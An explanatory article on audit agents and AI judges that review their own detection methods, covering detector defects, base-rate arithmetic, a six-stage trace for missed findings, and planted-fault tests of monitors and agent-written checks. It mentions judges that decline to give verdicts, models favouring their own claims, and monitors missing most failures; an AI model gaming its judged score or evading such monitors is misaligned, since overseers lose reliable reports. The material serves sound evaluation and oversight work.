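# Audit agents that find and correct defects in their own detection methods

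## What it means for an audit to inspect itself

An audit agent is an AI system that inspects other systems and reports the failures it finds. It may inspect program code, the written specifications that tell agents how to behave, or other AI agents, whose runs leave records of the steps they took and the tools they called. People usually have time to read only a sample of this material, but an agent can read all of it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes assurance departments that now use agents to test controls continuously over whole populations of cases.

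An audit agent can miss failures or report failures that never happened. Some audit agents therefore also inspect and correct their own detection methods, and apply what they learn to the design of the system they watch. Most of the direct evidence on this practice dates from 2026 and comes from preprints and case studies of a single system, often written by the person who built it.

### The parts of the loop

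The *system under audit* comprises the agents, code or specifications that the audit inspects. The *detector* turns their records into findings. It may be a fixed rule, a statistical monitor, or a prompted language model, which researchers call a *judge* when it scores records against written criteria. The *audit agent* runs the detector, interprets the results and reports them. A *detector review* inspects the detector for *detector defects*, meaning faults in the detector, its inputs or its reporting, as opposed to failures of the system under audit. The review can lead to a change in the detector, such as a rewritten rule, or in the system's design, for example when the review shows that the system never recorded what the detector needed.

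The system and the detector need separate names because every finding depends on both. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave language models arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on about 15% of calls. One of their detectors counted a result as verified only if the model repeated an earlier calculation. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the model used 6 without comment and got the right final answer. The detector recorded no verification, which was correct under its rule, but it would be a mistake to infer from that label that the model had accepted the error. Adeniji and colleagues therefore treat their detectors as instruments, not ground truth.

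A detector can also be the system under audit. Benchmarks for AI agents rely on verifiers, programs that decide whether an agent completed a task. *Veritas* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads the verifiers' source code and writes candidate answers to expose their mistakes. In one benchmark of 82 tasks, running these candidates confirmed that the verifiers for 27 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The researchers then tested the auditor itself on a verifier they had written to be correct and on another with a planted defect.

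In *PASSED with 252 findings. FAILED with 78. Which audit would you trust?*, Dariusz Newecki describes a small case in which a detector review led to both kinds of change. Newecki develops CORE, an open-source program that audits AI-written code against declared rules. CORE returned 252 findings one morning and 78 that evening, though nothing in production had changed. Ninety-one of the morning's findings marked source files as dead code because no chain of imports led to them from a declared entry point. All 91 files were in use, but the program loaded them while running and nobody had declared their directories as entry points. Newecki left the detector's method alone and declared the directories in a list under version and change control.

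Another 100 findings came from four rules that all stood in for one "modularity" score. The score lumped together files that were merely too long, which a program can split safely, and files that mixed jobs such as database access and screen output, where a person has to decide what belongs where. Newecki replaced the four rules with two. One flagged 19 files that were too long, and the other flagged 27 that mixed jobs. The second rule blocks further automatic work, so the evening audit failed although the morning audit had passed.

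Developers must now maintain the list of entry points as part of the system, but the list is also an input to the detector, so the gap in it could equally count as a detector defect. Either way, an automated fixer acting on the 91 findings would have deleted live code. Newecki, a developer writing first-hand about a product, gives no figure for how many real violations the old or new rules miss.

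### How the loop differs from self-criticism

A language model can also criticise and rewrite its own answer within a single conversation, a technique called self-refinement. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes this from an audit that works on stored files across many sessions. Self-refinement tests whether one piece of text is consistent with itself or with a set of criteria at that moment. In an audit across sessions, inconsistencies build up between rounds, a correction in one file can create a defect in another, and the inspector's blind spots carry over from each round to the next. But unlike a single conversation, stored records let an engineer who has changed a detector run it again on last week's records and see which findings appear or disappear.

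Self-review may also be biased. *AgentForesight* (2026) points out that a model reviews its own reasoning with the same parameters that made that reasoning look most plausible. The paper adds that self-review often turns a correct step into an incorrect one, and that in a group of agents these rewrites can break the work of others that relied on the original step. The paper proposes an external auditor, so its comparison may not be neutral. The same bias may also arise when a model reviews a detector it wrote.

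### Ancestry

Software engineers had met much of this problem by 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a formal inspection procedure developed at IBM. A team of about four people with fixed roles reads a design or program line by line to find errors, which are fixed afterwards. The moderator usually came from an unrelated project, to preserve objectivity. Before each session, the inspectors studied which types of error recent inspections had found most often, and used this to decide where to look. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan also measured how well inspection worked. In one insurance program of 4,439 statements, inspection found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found 8 more, while acceptance testing and six months of use found none, giving an "error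 detection efficiency" of 82%. That figure counts only errors that were eventually found, and Fagan warned that the published results would not represent every situation.

Two other traditions test the instrument itself. In mutation testing, programmers make small deliberate changes to a program and measure what share of them its tests detect, which indicates how good the tests are. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states the method's underlying assumption that a competent programmer's program is correct or close to correct, so small changes resemble the mistakes people really make. In regulated industries such as drug manufacturing, a laboratory must show that an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, within stated tolerances and under stated conditions, before anyone relies on its readings. Newecki takes the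 idea of detector review from this practice, and illustrates it in *My Audit Caught My Audit Being Wrong* with a thermometer that reads 37°C when the true temperature is 39°C and so distorts every reading in the same direction.

### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day, and in 20 of those runs an agent breaks a rule it should follow. The detector catches 80% of these violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs.

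| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of real failures that the detector does not flag, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures, here 2%.

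Three alarms in four are false, which surprises people who hear that the detector gets 80% of violations and 95% of sound runs right. The reason is that sound runs outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so that 5% of the sound runs comes to more than 80% of the violations. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

The same detector would have a precision of 80% with 200 violations a day and about 3% with 2 a day. A precision figure from one deployment is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where failures are rarer or more common. By the same formula, catching all 20 violations would raise precision only to 29%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

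Measuring these rates on real systems is harder, because somebody has to decide which cases count as failures and which as sound. *MANTA* (2026) presents a method that rearranges groups of agents when an audit of their records recommends a repair. Across 450 runs, the first audit flagged 64.1% of those that ended in an incorrect answer, at 37.5% precision. But the audit looks for faults in how agents coordinate, and nobody had labelled the records for such faults. *MANTA* uses wrong answers as a stand-in and cautions against reading the figures as true detection scores.

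The choice of sound cases matters as much. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied programs that AI agents write and that then run without a model watching. They altered the programs' environments and counted a failure when a program kept less than half its original score over ten episodes. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes. One monitor had learned the normal range of each program's recorded variables. In three task domains (two arcade games and a service that adds and removes servers), it raised false alarms on at most 3% of episodes in an unchanged environment. Where the environment had changed but the program still worked, the monitor raised alarms in 52% to 69% of cases. If the study had counted only episodes in unchanged environments as sound, it would have reported a false alarm rate of at most 3%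 in these domains.

The answer key used to score auditors can also be wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in sound records of financial agents and scored AI auditors on finding them. One planted change altered what the agent had meant to do, so that it no longer matched the approved value. This also broke a rule requiring a record of any such difference. The key omitted this second violation, so auditors that reported it received a false-positive penalty until the researchers corrected the key and rescored the stored responses.

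### What an empty report can mean

A report of "no findings" may mean that the system is sound, or that the detector cannot detect what is wrong with it. False alarms can help tell the two apart. The detector in the example of the 1,000 runs should produce about 49 of them on an ordinary day, so a day without any alarm would suggest that it had broken or that records had stopped reaching it. A detector that rarely raises false alarms gives no such hint. In AppWorld, a test suite in which programs compile daily reports from several applications, Cao and colleagues found that checks written by the coding agent Codex never raised an alarm on a program that still worked, but missed 89% of the 28 failures. They chose the failure criterion for AppWorld only after two earlier criteria had produced too few failures, but in a replication with 16 new programs and a criterion registered in advance,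 the checks missed 95%. Codex's checks also missed at least half of the failures in three of the other four domains, but caught all eight in the fourth, the survival game Craftax. Codex could repair every AppWorld failure that its checks had missed once the researchers called it back, so the missing alarms left fixable failures in place.

A detector may also check the wrong property of its records. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service provider's measurements of 298 web pages whose content had changed. The length in bytes had stayed the same on 294 of them, so a check on length alone would have missed almost all of the changes.

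Sometimes a detector works but someone misreads its output. Newecki once concluded that a CORE rule had stopped firing after a text search for the rule's name in the terminal output returned nothing. The display library had shortened the name to fit a column, and the stored report file contained both of the rule's findings.

Repeated audits can miss basic failures. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) examines standard command-line utilities that AI agents wrote and then audited in repeated rounds. The audits found many local defects but could not establish that the programs worked in realistic use. The text-search tool grep lacked a documented option, which four audit rounds and two sets of tests failed to catch. After passing its agent-written tests and going through more than 20 audit rounds, the build tool make could at first build little beyond a simple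 C program.

### What a falling count can mean

Suppose that in the 1,000-run example the number of alarms drops from 65 a day to 57. The agents may have improved, with violations falling from 20 to 9. The detector may have got worse, catching 8 of the 20 violations instead of 16. Or it may have improved, with its false-alarm rate falling from 5% to about 4.2%. Each of these changes gives 57 alarms after rounding, so a chart of daily alarms would look the same.

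Newecki's findings fell from 252 to 78 because the rules improved and the declaration of entry points became more complete. A count can also rise without anything going wrong in the system. In *My AI Governance System Passed Its Own Audit*, Newecki added one rule to CORE, and findings rose from 349 to 380 and the verdict changed from pass to fail. Calboreanu's nine-round audit of agent specifications ended with no findings, but its scope widened along the way, so the declining counts reflect both removed defects and changes in the audit.

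The risk is greatest when the detector that prompted a repair also judges whether the repair worked. *MANTA* counts a problem as cleared if the next audit no longer reports it, and by that measure 87 of 146 problems (59.6%) cleared. The paper notes that this comparison relies on the audit's own outputs. Some of the 87 problems may therefore remain without being reported.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, based on interviews with four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for companies. They write that fewer observed failures may reflect a better system, but may also result from a changed detector, an outdated generator of test attacks, or a shift in the tests. They recommend that teams keep version records of the auditing agents and their prompts alongside those of the system, and evaluate those agents periodically. Without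 such records, someone comparing this month's failure count with last month's can't tell whether the detector changed.

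## Tracing a suspicious result to the system or to the detector

An audit result can look wrong when a rule reports nothing on a file that plainly breaks it, or reports many findings on files that seem sound. The fault may lie in the system under audit or anywhere in the detector, from the written rule to the displayed result. To locate it, an engineer can trace one suspicious case through the detector, looking for a record of what the program did at each stage.

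### Following one case through the detector

When a finding is missing, the trace has six stages.

1. *Did the audit program load the rule?* The evidence is the program's own list of the rules it loaded in that run, with the check it used for each. The rule's file on disk proves little, because a program may skip a rule that it cannot read or has no check for. CORE once reported 115 declared rules and 99 executed ones and still returned a pass. Newecki does not explain what happened to the other 16.
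2. *Was the case in scope?* Most rules apply to some files or runs and exempt others. The engineer needs the list of cases that remained after the program had applied every pattern and exemption, and the suspicious case should be on it.
3. *Did the check run on the case?* A log entry for this rule and this case settles the question. The absence of an error message does not, since a check that never started raises no errors either.
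4. *Did a filter remove the finding?* Audit tools merge duplicates, apply lists of exceptions and discard findings that score low on confidence. The evidence is a log of removals with a reason for each.
5. *Did the program write the finding to the record?* The engineer opens the stored report file and looks for the rule and the case.
6. *Did the display show the record correctly?* The engineer compares the screen with the stored file.

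Starting at stage 5 is often quicker, because the stored report usually takes seconds to open and a finding in it shows that the first five stages worked. If the finding is absent, the engineer can run the check directly on the case, outside the audit program. If that run returns the finding, the fault is in how the audit program selects cases, calls the check or handles its results. If it returns nothing, either the check is faulty or the system is sound, and somebody has to read the case to decide.

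The agent needs a primary record at each stage, meaning the data that the program itself wrote at that point. Terminal tables, dashboards and summaries are made for people to read, so they shorten long names, round numbers and leave out rows. A person who knows this can allow for it, but a text search for a full name will miss the shortened one.

### The blind spot that did not exist

Newecki searched CORE's terminal output and got a mistaken result because the display had shortened a rule's name, which shows that a rendered table can mislead. The account is a developer's report on his own product, with no outside check. Newecki, a quality manager who runs an IT asset management process, describes himself as closer to a lawmaker than a programmer.

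The rule requires every class whose name ends in "Agent" to call a tracing function, so that an agent's work leaves a trail. Newecki reports that his notes recorded no findings for SelfHealingAgent, which contained no such call and should have been flagged. His search term, "tracing.mandatory", did not match the name on the screen, which was cut off as "autonomy.tracing.mandat…".

He then checked the stages using CORE's own data. The program had loaded the rule and connected it to the right checking engine, the file was in scope, the engine had run on it, and the filter had suppressed nothing. The stored report contained the finding, a warning at line 51 that the call was missing. He then ran the check on the file without the audit program and got the same message.

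That direct run used the same checking code as the audit, so it shows that the audit program passed the result on correctly, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the check's logic. The evidence for the finding is that the class had no reference to the tracer.

Newecki had almost recorded a blind spot in CORE that did not exist. He writes that he might then have built a workaround for it and left the unreliable search method in place. In his view, a wrong finding about an audit rule is worse than a missing one, because it makes people confident and misdirects them. His own experience does not clearly support this ranking. The false blind spot would have caused him some unnecessary work, whereas a real gap in CORE's rules that he found on another occasion had hidden 31 violations for months.

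### When every stage passes and the finding is wrong

A detector can load its rule, run it and report the result faithfully, and still be wrong. In April 2026, Newecki added a rule to CORE that checks the order of imports in Python files. The rule reported 152 violations, even though he had just run Ruff, a tool that sorts imports, and it had left nothing to fix.

He picked the simplest file on the list and worked out by hand how the rule had classified each import. One line imported code from a neighbouring file called "hub". The rule did not recognise this kind of import and, because "hub" was neither in Python's standard library nor in its list of the project's own folders, classified it as an outside package. Outside packages should come before the project's own code, and this line came after, so the rule reported a violation. Ruff puts imports from neighbouring files in a separate group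 that belongs last, so it accepted the file.

The rule's hard-coded list of project folders was also too short. It had five names, while Ruff read eight from the project's configuration. Newecki corrected the classification and moved the list into a settings file, and the 152 findings fell to zero.

This agreement between rule and fixer is weak evidence that the corrected rule works, because Ruff had already cleaned the files and a rule that never flagged anything would have given the same result. Newecki reports no test of the corrected rule on a file with imports in the wrong order. He recommends checking, before anyone activates a new rule, that it flags the same files the fixer would change. CORE did not yet enforce this check. He notes that if automatic repair had been running, the program would have kept sending out fixes that changed nothing.

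### Defects in a scoring tool

Research code has the same problems. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result* (Kwon, 2026) compares ways of using AI models to review code. The preprint found no reliable difference between them, but it lists faults in the tools that produced its numbers.

A person did the first scoring and counted three, one, one and one claims on four runs in which the reviewer had returned an empty answer. Kwon then rebuilt the scorer and measured everything again.

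In a later fault, a program counted output folders and recorded that all 24 pairs of runs had finished and were ready for scoring. The main metric, however, used the list of confirmed findings, and that file existed for only 16 of the 24 runs on each side of the comparison. Only two pairs had output from all the planned models. A safeguard should have caught the runs that failed when a model provider's usage quota ran out, but it looked for second-round failures under first-round file names and missed 16 of them.

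Another safeguard searched for signs of exhausted quotas, including 429, the standard web code for "too many requests". It found 429 inside the number 4294967295, which appeared in the text of a review finding. It also missed two real limit messages because their wording was not on its list. The text it searched included the code under review, where a logging line contained the words "Rate limit exceeded".

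Two of 17 scoring calls returned an empty reply with a success code because the model had used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning. The scorer recorded zero items for them. The metric was the share of review claims that a reader could disprove from the file alone. An interim tally affected by this fault put it at 100%, compared with 85.4% for the full set. Another scoring script in the same project already guarded against such replies, but nobody had copied the safeguard over.

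Kwon draws two remedies from these faults. The completion check should read the same file as the main metric. A program should also test whether every planned model produced output, rather than search for known failure messages, because a list of those will always be incomplete.

Kwon also made nearly the same mistake as Newecki. In an earlier draft, Kwon said that 113 review claims had vanished without any record, because they were in neither the list of confirmed findings nor the list of dropped ones. The record was in the pipeline's log, which marked those runs as unreviewed and included a warning that an empty list there did not mean clean code. Kwon retracted the statement the same day.

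Both cases are reasons for a detector to record "checked and found nothing", "did not check" and "could not decide" as separate values, since a blank or a zero can mean any of the three.

Kwon's account is also self-reported. The preprint does not include the scripts or the plans written before the experiments. Most are available on request, but Kwon withholds three files because they contain a private network address. The catalogue is detailed and unflattering to its author, which counts in its favour, but readers cannot yet check it.

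### Kinds of detector defect

The table lists ten kinds of detector defect. Some of the examples come from BIXBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks for AI agents. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 50 of these tasks, including their instructions, reference solutions and scoring methods.

| Defect | Example | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
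| Missing coverage | CORE had a written requirement on AI calls but no check for it; when Newecki added one, 31 old violations appeared | A requirement has no check, or the program runs fewer rules than the project declares |
| Wrong scope | Kwon's start-up test covered one of the two model families that the pipeline needed | The detector examined fewer cases than exist |
| Wrong threshold | One BIXBench task appears to have an inverted range of accepted values, according to Tu and colleagues | Known correct answers fail, or a small change in the limit reverses many verdicts |
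| Parsing fault | The scoring code for another BIXBench task appears to strip the minus sign from answers | The flagged text does not contain the reported fault, or the false findings all share one form |
| Faulty reference label | A BIXBench reference solution counted a gene as protein-coding, and expert reviewers corrected it | Independent solvers agree with one another but not with the answer key |
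| Judge bias | A judge holds to one reference solution and rejects other valid answers | Verdicts change with wording, order or authorship while the content stays the same |
| Refusal to judge | One of Kwon's judges rejected all 24 fabricated claims but gave no verdict on any of six true ones | Many cases end without a verdict, and the score leaves them out |
| Suppression | Alibaba's Open Code Review has a filter that deletes comments and, by Kwon's reading of its code, keeps no list or count of them | The detector produces more findings than it reports, and no log explains the difference |
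| Reporting fault | CORE's terminal table cut off a rule's name | The display and the stored record disagree |
| Drift | Newecki's diagnostic notes gave outdated locations for two program modules | Old, unchanged records give new results, or notes and settings no longer match the system |

The six-stage trace finds missing coverage, wrong scope, suppression and reporting faults, because each leaves a gap between one record and the next. Wrong thresholds, parsing faults, faulty labels and biased judges can go unnoticed at every stage. Finding those requires examining the case itself or testing the detector on cases with known answers.

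Newecki's repair of the missing coverage shows that closing one gap can leave another. Programs were required to read an AI model's role from a declared file, never to have it written directly into the code. A text search found 32 offending calls in 28 files, one of them in the component that repairs other violations. The new rule found 31, perhaps because it exempts the file that implements the function, though Newecki does not say so. The rule also matches only a role name in double quotes straight after the opening bracket, so it would miss a call with the name in single quotes, which means the same in Python.

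A judge can look better than it is if it declines to give verdicts. Kwon's judge would have had a perfect score on the 24 fabricated claims alone, but it gave no verdict on 62.7% of claims across the whole study. Kwon therefore reports only that share and does not use the judge's verdicts. Another model accepted all six true claims, but Kwon discounts that result because the same model had written the claims and a judge may favour its own work.

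Several defects can also contribute to one result. CORE's import rule misread imports from neighbouring files and relied on an incomplete list, so fixing only one of these faults would have left some of the 152 false findings.

### Using language models to inspect a benchmark

Tu and colleagues tested whether language models can find such defects without help. Their auditor, BenchGuard, examines each benchmark task's instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and software environment. Many defects appear only when an auditor compares these parts. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data tasks, one instruction specified molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the evaluation script looked for drug names.

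BenchGuard puts all four parts into one prompt per task and asks a model to work through them in order. The model must merge findings that a single fix would resolve and split any finding that needs two fixes. For each finding, it cites lines of code and gives an uncalibrated severity rating and confidence score. BenchGuard also runs some fixed checks. It relies mainly on reading, whereas the auditor in *Veritas* ran candidate answers to confirm suspected problems.

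The researchers measured recall, the share of known issues that the auditor finds, on the 50 BIXBench tasks because domain experts had already re-reviewed them. The experts had revised 17 tasks, and the researchers divided these revisions into 24 issues. Twenty-one were instructions that left out something a solver needed, such as which genes to include. The other three were errors in the reference solution. Four of the six researchers list an affiliation with Phylo, the company that published the revised set, though according to the paper the experts made their revisions independently of BenchGuard.

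Five models audited the 50 tasks in under 12 minutes for $14.38 in total. Together they identified 20 of the 24 issues, or 83%. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13. Only 11 issues were found by at least three models, so the 83% counts any issue that at least one model reported. In a separate test, the coding agent Codex followed BenchGuard's procedure by itself and also matched 20 issues, while Claude Code matched 14.

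Giving the auditors summaries of agents' attempts at the tasks had mixed effects. The pooled total rose from 20 to 21, but Claude Opus 4.6's total fell from 13 to 8.

These counts depend on another detector, a language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) that compared each finding with each expert issue and decided whether they described the same problem, partly matched or were unrelated. Its instructions were to choose a partial match over "unrelated" when in doubt. Two other models then judged the same 247 pairs. GPT-5.4 credited the auditors with 19 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 17, so recall ranges from 71% to 83% across the three models. If partial matches count, the three models give 23, 24 and 23 issues.

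The published figure of 20 is the highest of the three exact counts. The researchers checked every exact match behind it by hand and found none wrong, which supports the figure, but they were checking their own result. The sample is also small, so even with perfect matching, 20 out of 24 is compatible with a true recall of roughly 64% to 93%.

BenchGuard's results on ScienceAgentBench are weaker evidence of recall. The benchmark's team confirmed 12 defects, and the five models together found 11 of them from the task files alone. But the BenchGuard researchers had found all 12 through their own auditing, so the list could not include defects that this kind of audit misses. The benchmark team's confirmation is still good evidence that the defects were real. After the team repaired the benchmark, one small model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while another model's score on a different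 measure fell from 43.1% to 41.2%.

Much less is known about false findings. The five models produced 383 findings on the BIXBench tasks, counting repeats, and 272 of them did not match, even partly, any issue the experts had identified. The published rates imply that about 220 findings were on the 33 tasks that the experts had left unchanged, or about 1.3 per model per task.

The researchers sorted the 272 unmatched findings in under an hour:

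- 112 were general complaints about scoring that showed no actual harm;
- 48 disputed defensible scientific choices;
- 44 asked for information that the test environment already supplied;
- 44 were valid requests for clarification that would not affect a score;
- 24 pointed to serious contradictions between parts of a task.

Those 24 covered five distinct problems. In one, the reference solution removed two samples from the data, which the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. The other four include the reversed range and the lost minus sign. The researchers call all five strong possible inconsistencies but do not count them as confirmed defects. Because the experts' list is incomplete, the 29% of findings that at least partly matched it measures only agreement with the experts, and BenchGuard's precision remains unknown.

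## Testing the detector on failures known in advance

BenchGuard's recall was measured against a list of faults that experts had compiled earlier, and the list was incomplete. A tester who plants the failures instead knows which ones the detector should report, and can count how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

Mutation testing works on this principle. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) gives the standard terms. Each altered copy of a program is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* it if their results differ from those for the original. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

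*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same method works on language-model judges. The judges listed the faults in a diagram of an application's main concepts, given a written description of the application. The researchers planted one defect in each of 547 diagrams, such as a missing concept or a property from an unrelated field. Across six combinations of model and prompt, the judges caught 82.4% of the defects. They caught 97.8% of the properties from unrelated fields but only 62.3% of the missing properties, so a test of mostly obvious defects would have given a much better score.

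A judge can also score well by reporting many defects, including false ones. GPT-5-mini caught 86.6% of the planted defects and GPT-5.3-codex caught 87.1%. But when experts reviewed the judges' reports on ten diagrams without planted defects, they accepted 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's and 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's.

### Designing the test

The person who plants the failures should know the system and its task but not the detector. Someone who knows what the detector looks for is likely to plant failures of that kind, even without meaning to.

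The tester then has to confirm that each planted fault caused a failure. If the altered code never runs, a detector that reports nothing has missed nothing. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults planted in the cloud software OpenStack, lists four points to check:

- the altered code is valid and will deploy;
- the change stays within the intended part of the system;
- the test workload runs the altered code;
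- running it has a visible effect.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) plants faults between agents and the tools, models and other agents they call, and distinguishes faults that cause a real mismatch in the output from those that have no effect. The evidence of failure should come from a score that does not depend on the detector, because otherwise the test would leave out the failures the detector cannot recognise.

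The test also needs cases without a failure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled requests correctly, and a program introduced a single fault into copies of these runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The test set had 100 sound runs and 300 faulty ones. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect these faults, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind, and flagged the sound originals of those runs just as often.

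Mohammadi therefore takes the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtracts the share of their sound originals that it flags. The difference was zero for the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 sound runs. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, but it could not tell faulty runs from sound ones.

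The controls should also include cases where something changed but nothing failed. One monitor that Cao and colleagues tested rarely raised an alarm in an unchanged environment, so a test without harmless changes would have missed most of its needless alarms.

The tester should report three figures separately: the share of confirmed failures that the detector misses, its false alarm rate on unchanged cases, and its false alarm rate on changed but working cases. A single figure could hide whether the detector reports too little or too much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives an example of each, in tests that language models wrote from a specification alone. GLM-5.2's tests rejected 83.5% of wrong programs, but only 42.2% of its test suites accepted the correct one. Fable 5's tests accepted the correct program in 55.9% of cases but rejected only 13% of the wrong ones, though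 the 13% figure comes from only seven code repositories.

### A test across five tasks

Cao and colleagues used these controls to study whether an agent that writes a good program also writes checks that reveal when the program stops working.

The two arcade games were Kangaroo and Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The other three tasks were Craftax, the online service, and AppWorld. Codex wrote the programs behind the main results. Claude Code and five open models wrote programs for parts of the study.

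Each agent ran its program, studied the mistakes and revised the code. After revision, Codex's server programs met the service target in about 15 of every 16 hours, compared with 0.7 before. The researchers then froze the programs for the test.

Some program formats required the agent to write down the conditions its rules relied on, each with a check that ran at every step. A check could confirm the condition, contradict it or do neither. In most tasks, an episode (one game or one simulated day) counted as having an alarm if a check contradicted its condition at least three times and more often than it confirmed it.

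The researchers changed the environment to make the programs fail. In Seaquest, one change swapped the up and down controls. In the server task, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three, and in AppWorld, a music service listed only the first track of each playlist. Isolated Codex sessions wrote 72 of the 81 changes from the environment's code and a description of the task, without seeing the programs or their results, so the researchers call these changes *blind*. The researchers wrote the other nine themselves. They kept a change only if there was evidence that the task was still possible.

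An independent evaluator scored each frozen program before and after a change, and a program counted as failed if it kept less than half of its original score. The choice of threshold made little difference. The Seaquest checks missed 51% of failures at a threshold of 0.3, 52% at 0.5 and 57% at 0.7. But a program that lost 40% of its score still counted as working, so some of the alarms on "working" programs may have been justified.

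The researchers then called the agent that had written the program back to every failure, whether or not there had been an alarm, and did not tell it what had changed. They counted the failure as repaired if the revised program reached at least half of the original score. The share of failures that a detector misses and the agent then repairs is

G = (1/N) Σ (1 − d) r,

where N is the number of failures and the sum runs over all of them. For each failure, d is 1 if the detector raised an alarm in at least half of the ten episodes and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 if the agent repaired the program and 0 otherwise. A failure adds to the sum only if the detector missed it and the agent fixed it. In the server task, Codex's programs with checks failed 25 times, the checks missed 16 of these failures, and Codex repaired all 16, so G is 64%. It was 48% in Seaquest and 89% in AppWorld.

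G leaves out failures that the agent could not have repaired, since an alarm would not have helped there. In the server task, G was only 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 9% for gemma-4-31B because these models' repairs failed.

### What the detectors missed

Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with two external detectors. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when an episode's success count falls below half of the program's average over 20 normal episodes. The *general monitor* learns the normal range of each recorded variable, also from 20 normal episodes. The researchers revised this monitor on earlier Seaquest changes, then fixed its rules before testing it on new ones.

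In each table cell, the first figure is the share of failures missed, and the second is the share of changed but working cases that triggered an alarm. Codex wrote all the programs.

| Task | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168 failures) | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Servers (25) | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
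| AppWorld (28) | 89% / 0% | not available | 61% / 40% |
| Craftax (8) | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

The outcome rule did well partly because it closely resembles the definition of failure. Even so, it shows that a useful check can be very short. The rule is one line of code, and it missed 7% to 9% of failures in three tasks where the agents' own checks missed more than half. The rule needs a success count that the program can read as it runs. AppWorld has none, because a program there cannot tell whether its report is correct.

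The general monitor detects change, whether or not the change does any harm. Of the changed Seaquest cases it flagged, 36% were failures, compared with 82% of those flagged by the outcome rule and 51% of those flagged by the programs' own checks. In Craftax it was useless because it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed.

Codex did better when the researchers asked it for a monitor after it had finished the program. In Seaquest, the monitors it wrote on request missed 25% of failures and raised alarms on 8% of working cases. It could also recognise failures in unlabelled recordings of its own programs, reporting a changed environment in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes and in none of the 80 unchanged ones.

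### Why the checks missed failures

One of Codex's Seaquest programs assumed that reaching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board, and the check for this was correct. A blind change then made divers turn away as the submarine approached. The submarine never reached a diver, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none, with no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The failure was visible in the records, because the number of divers on board had stopped changing, but no check covered that.

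Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the programs fixed and adding *relations* to what the checks examined, where a relation is one statistic of one recorded variable. When they added relations that had revealed the same change in other programs, misses fell from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in the server task and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated relations left misses at 50%, 63% and 48%. Choosing the useful relations required knowing the change, but 32 relations drawn at random did about as well, with 4%, 4% and 15% missed. But all the relations came from the general monitor's list, so the experiment shows that the records held the evidence, but doesn't show that an agent would find it alone.

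Changing the number of contradictions required for an alarm did not solve the problem. When the researchers recalculated the Seaquest alarms with thresholds between one and 20, the miss rate ranged from 49% to 73%, and 17% to 20% of unchanged episodes still had alarms. A rule that also tracked how often each check had confirmed its condition missed 15% and raised alarms on 4% of unchanged episodes, although the researchers chose its settings using the same data. Such a rule can detect when a check has stopped returning verdicts, as happened with the divers.

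A standard result in statistics explains why a better threshold cannot make up for missing evidence. For any detector,

share of failures caught ≤ false-alarm rate + D,

where D measures how far the data that the detector reads differ between healthy and failing runs, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D is zero, the detector can catch failures no more often than it raises false alarms. That was the position of Mohammadi's judge when the fault left the reply unchanged.

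Further rounds of improvement only partly helped. In the server task, the checks missed 95% of failures in the first generation of programs, 79% in the second and 64% in the third. An agent kept a new version only if it performed the task better, so nothing in the process rewarded better checks.

### Stating what the checks are for

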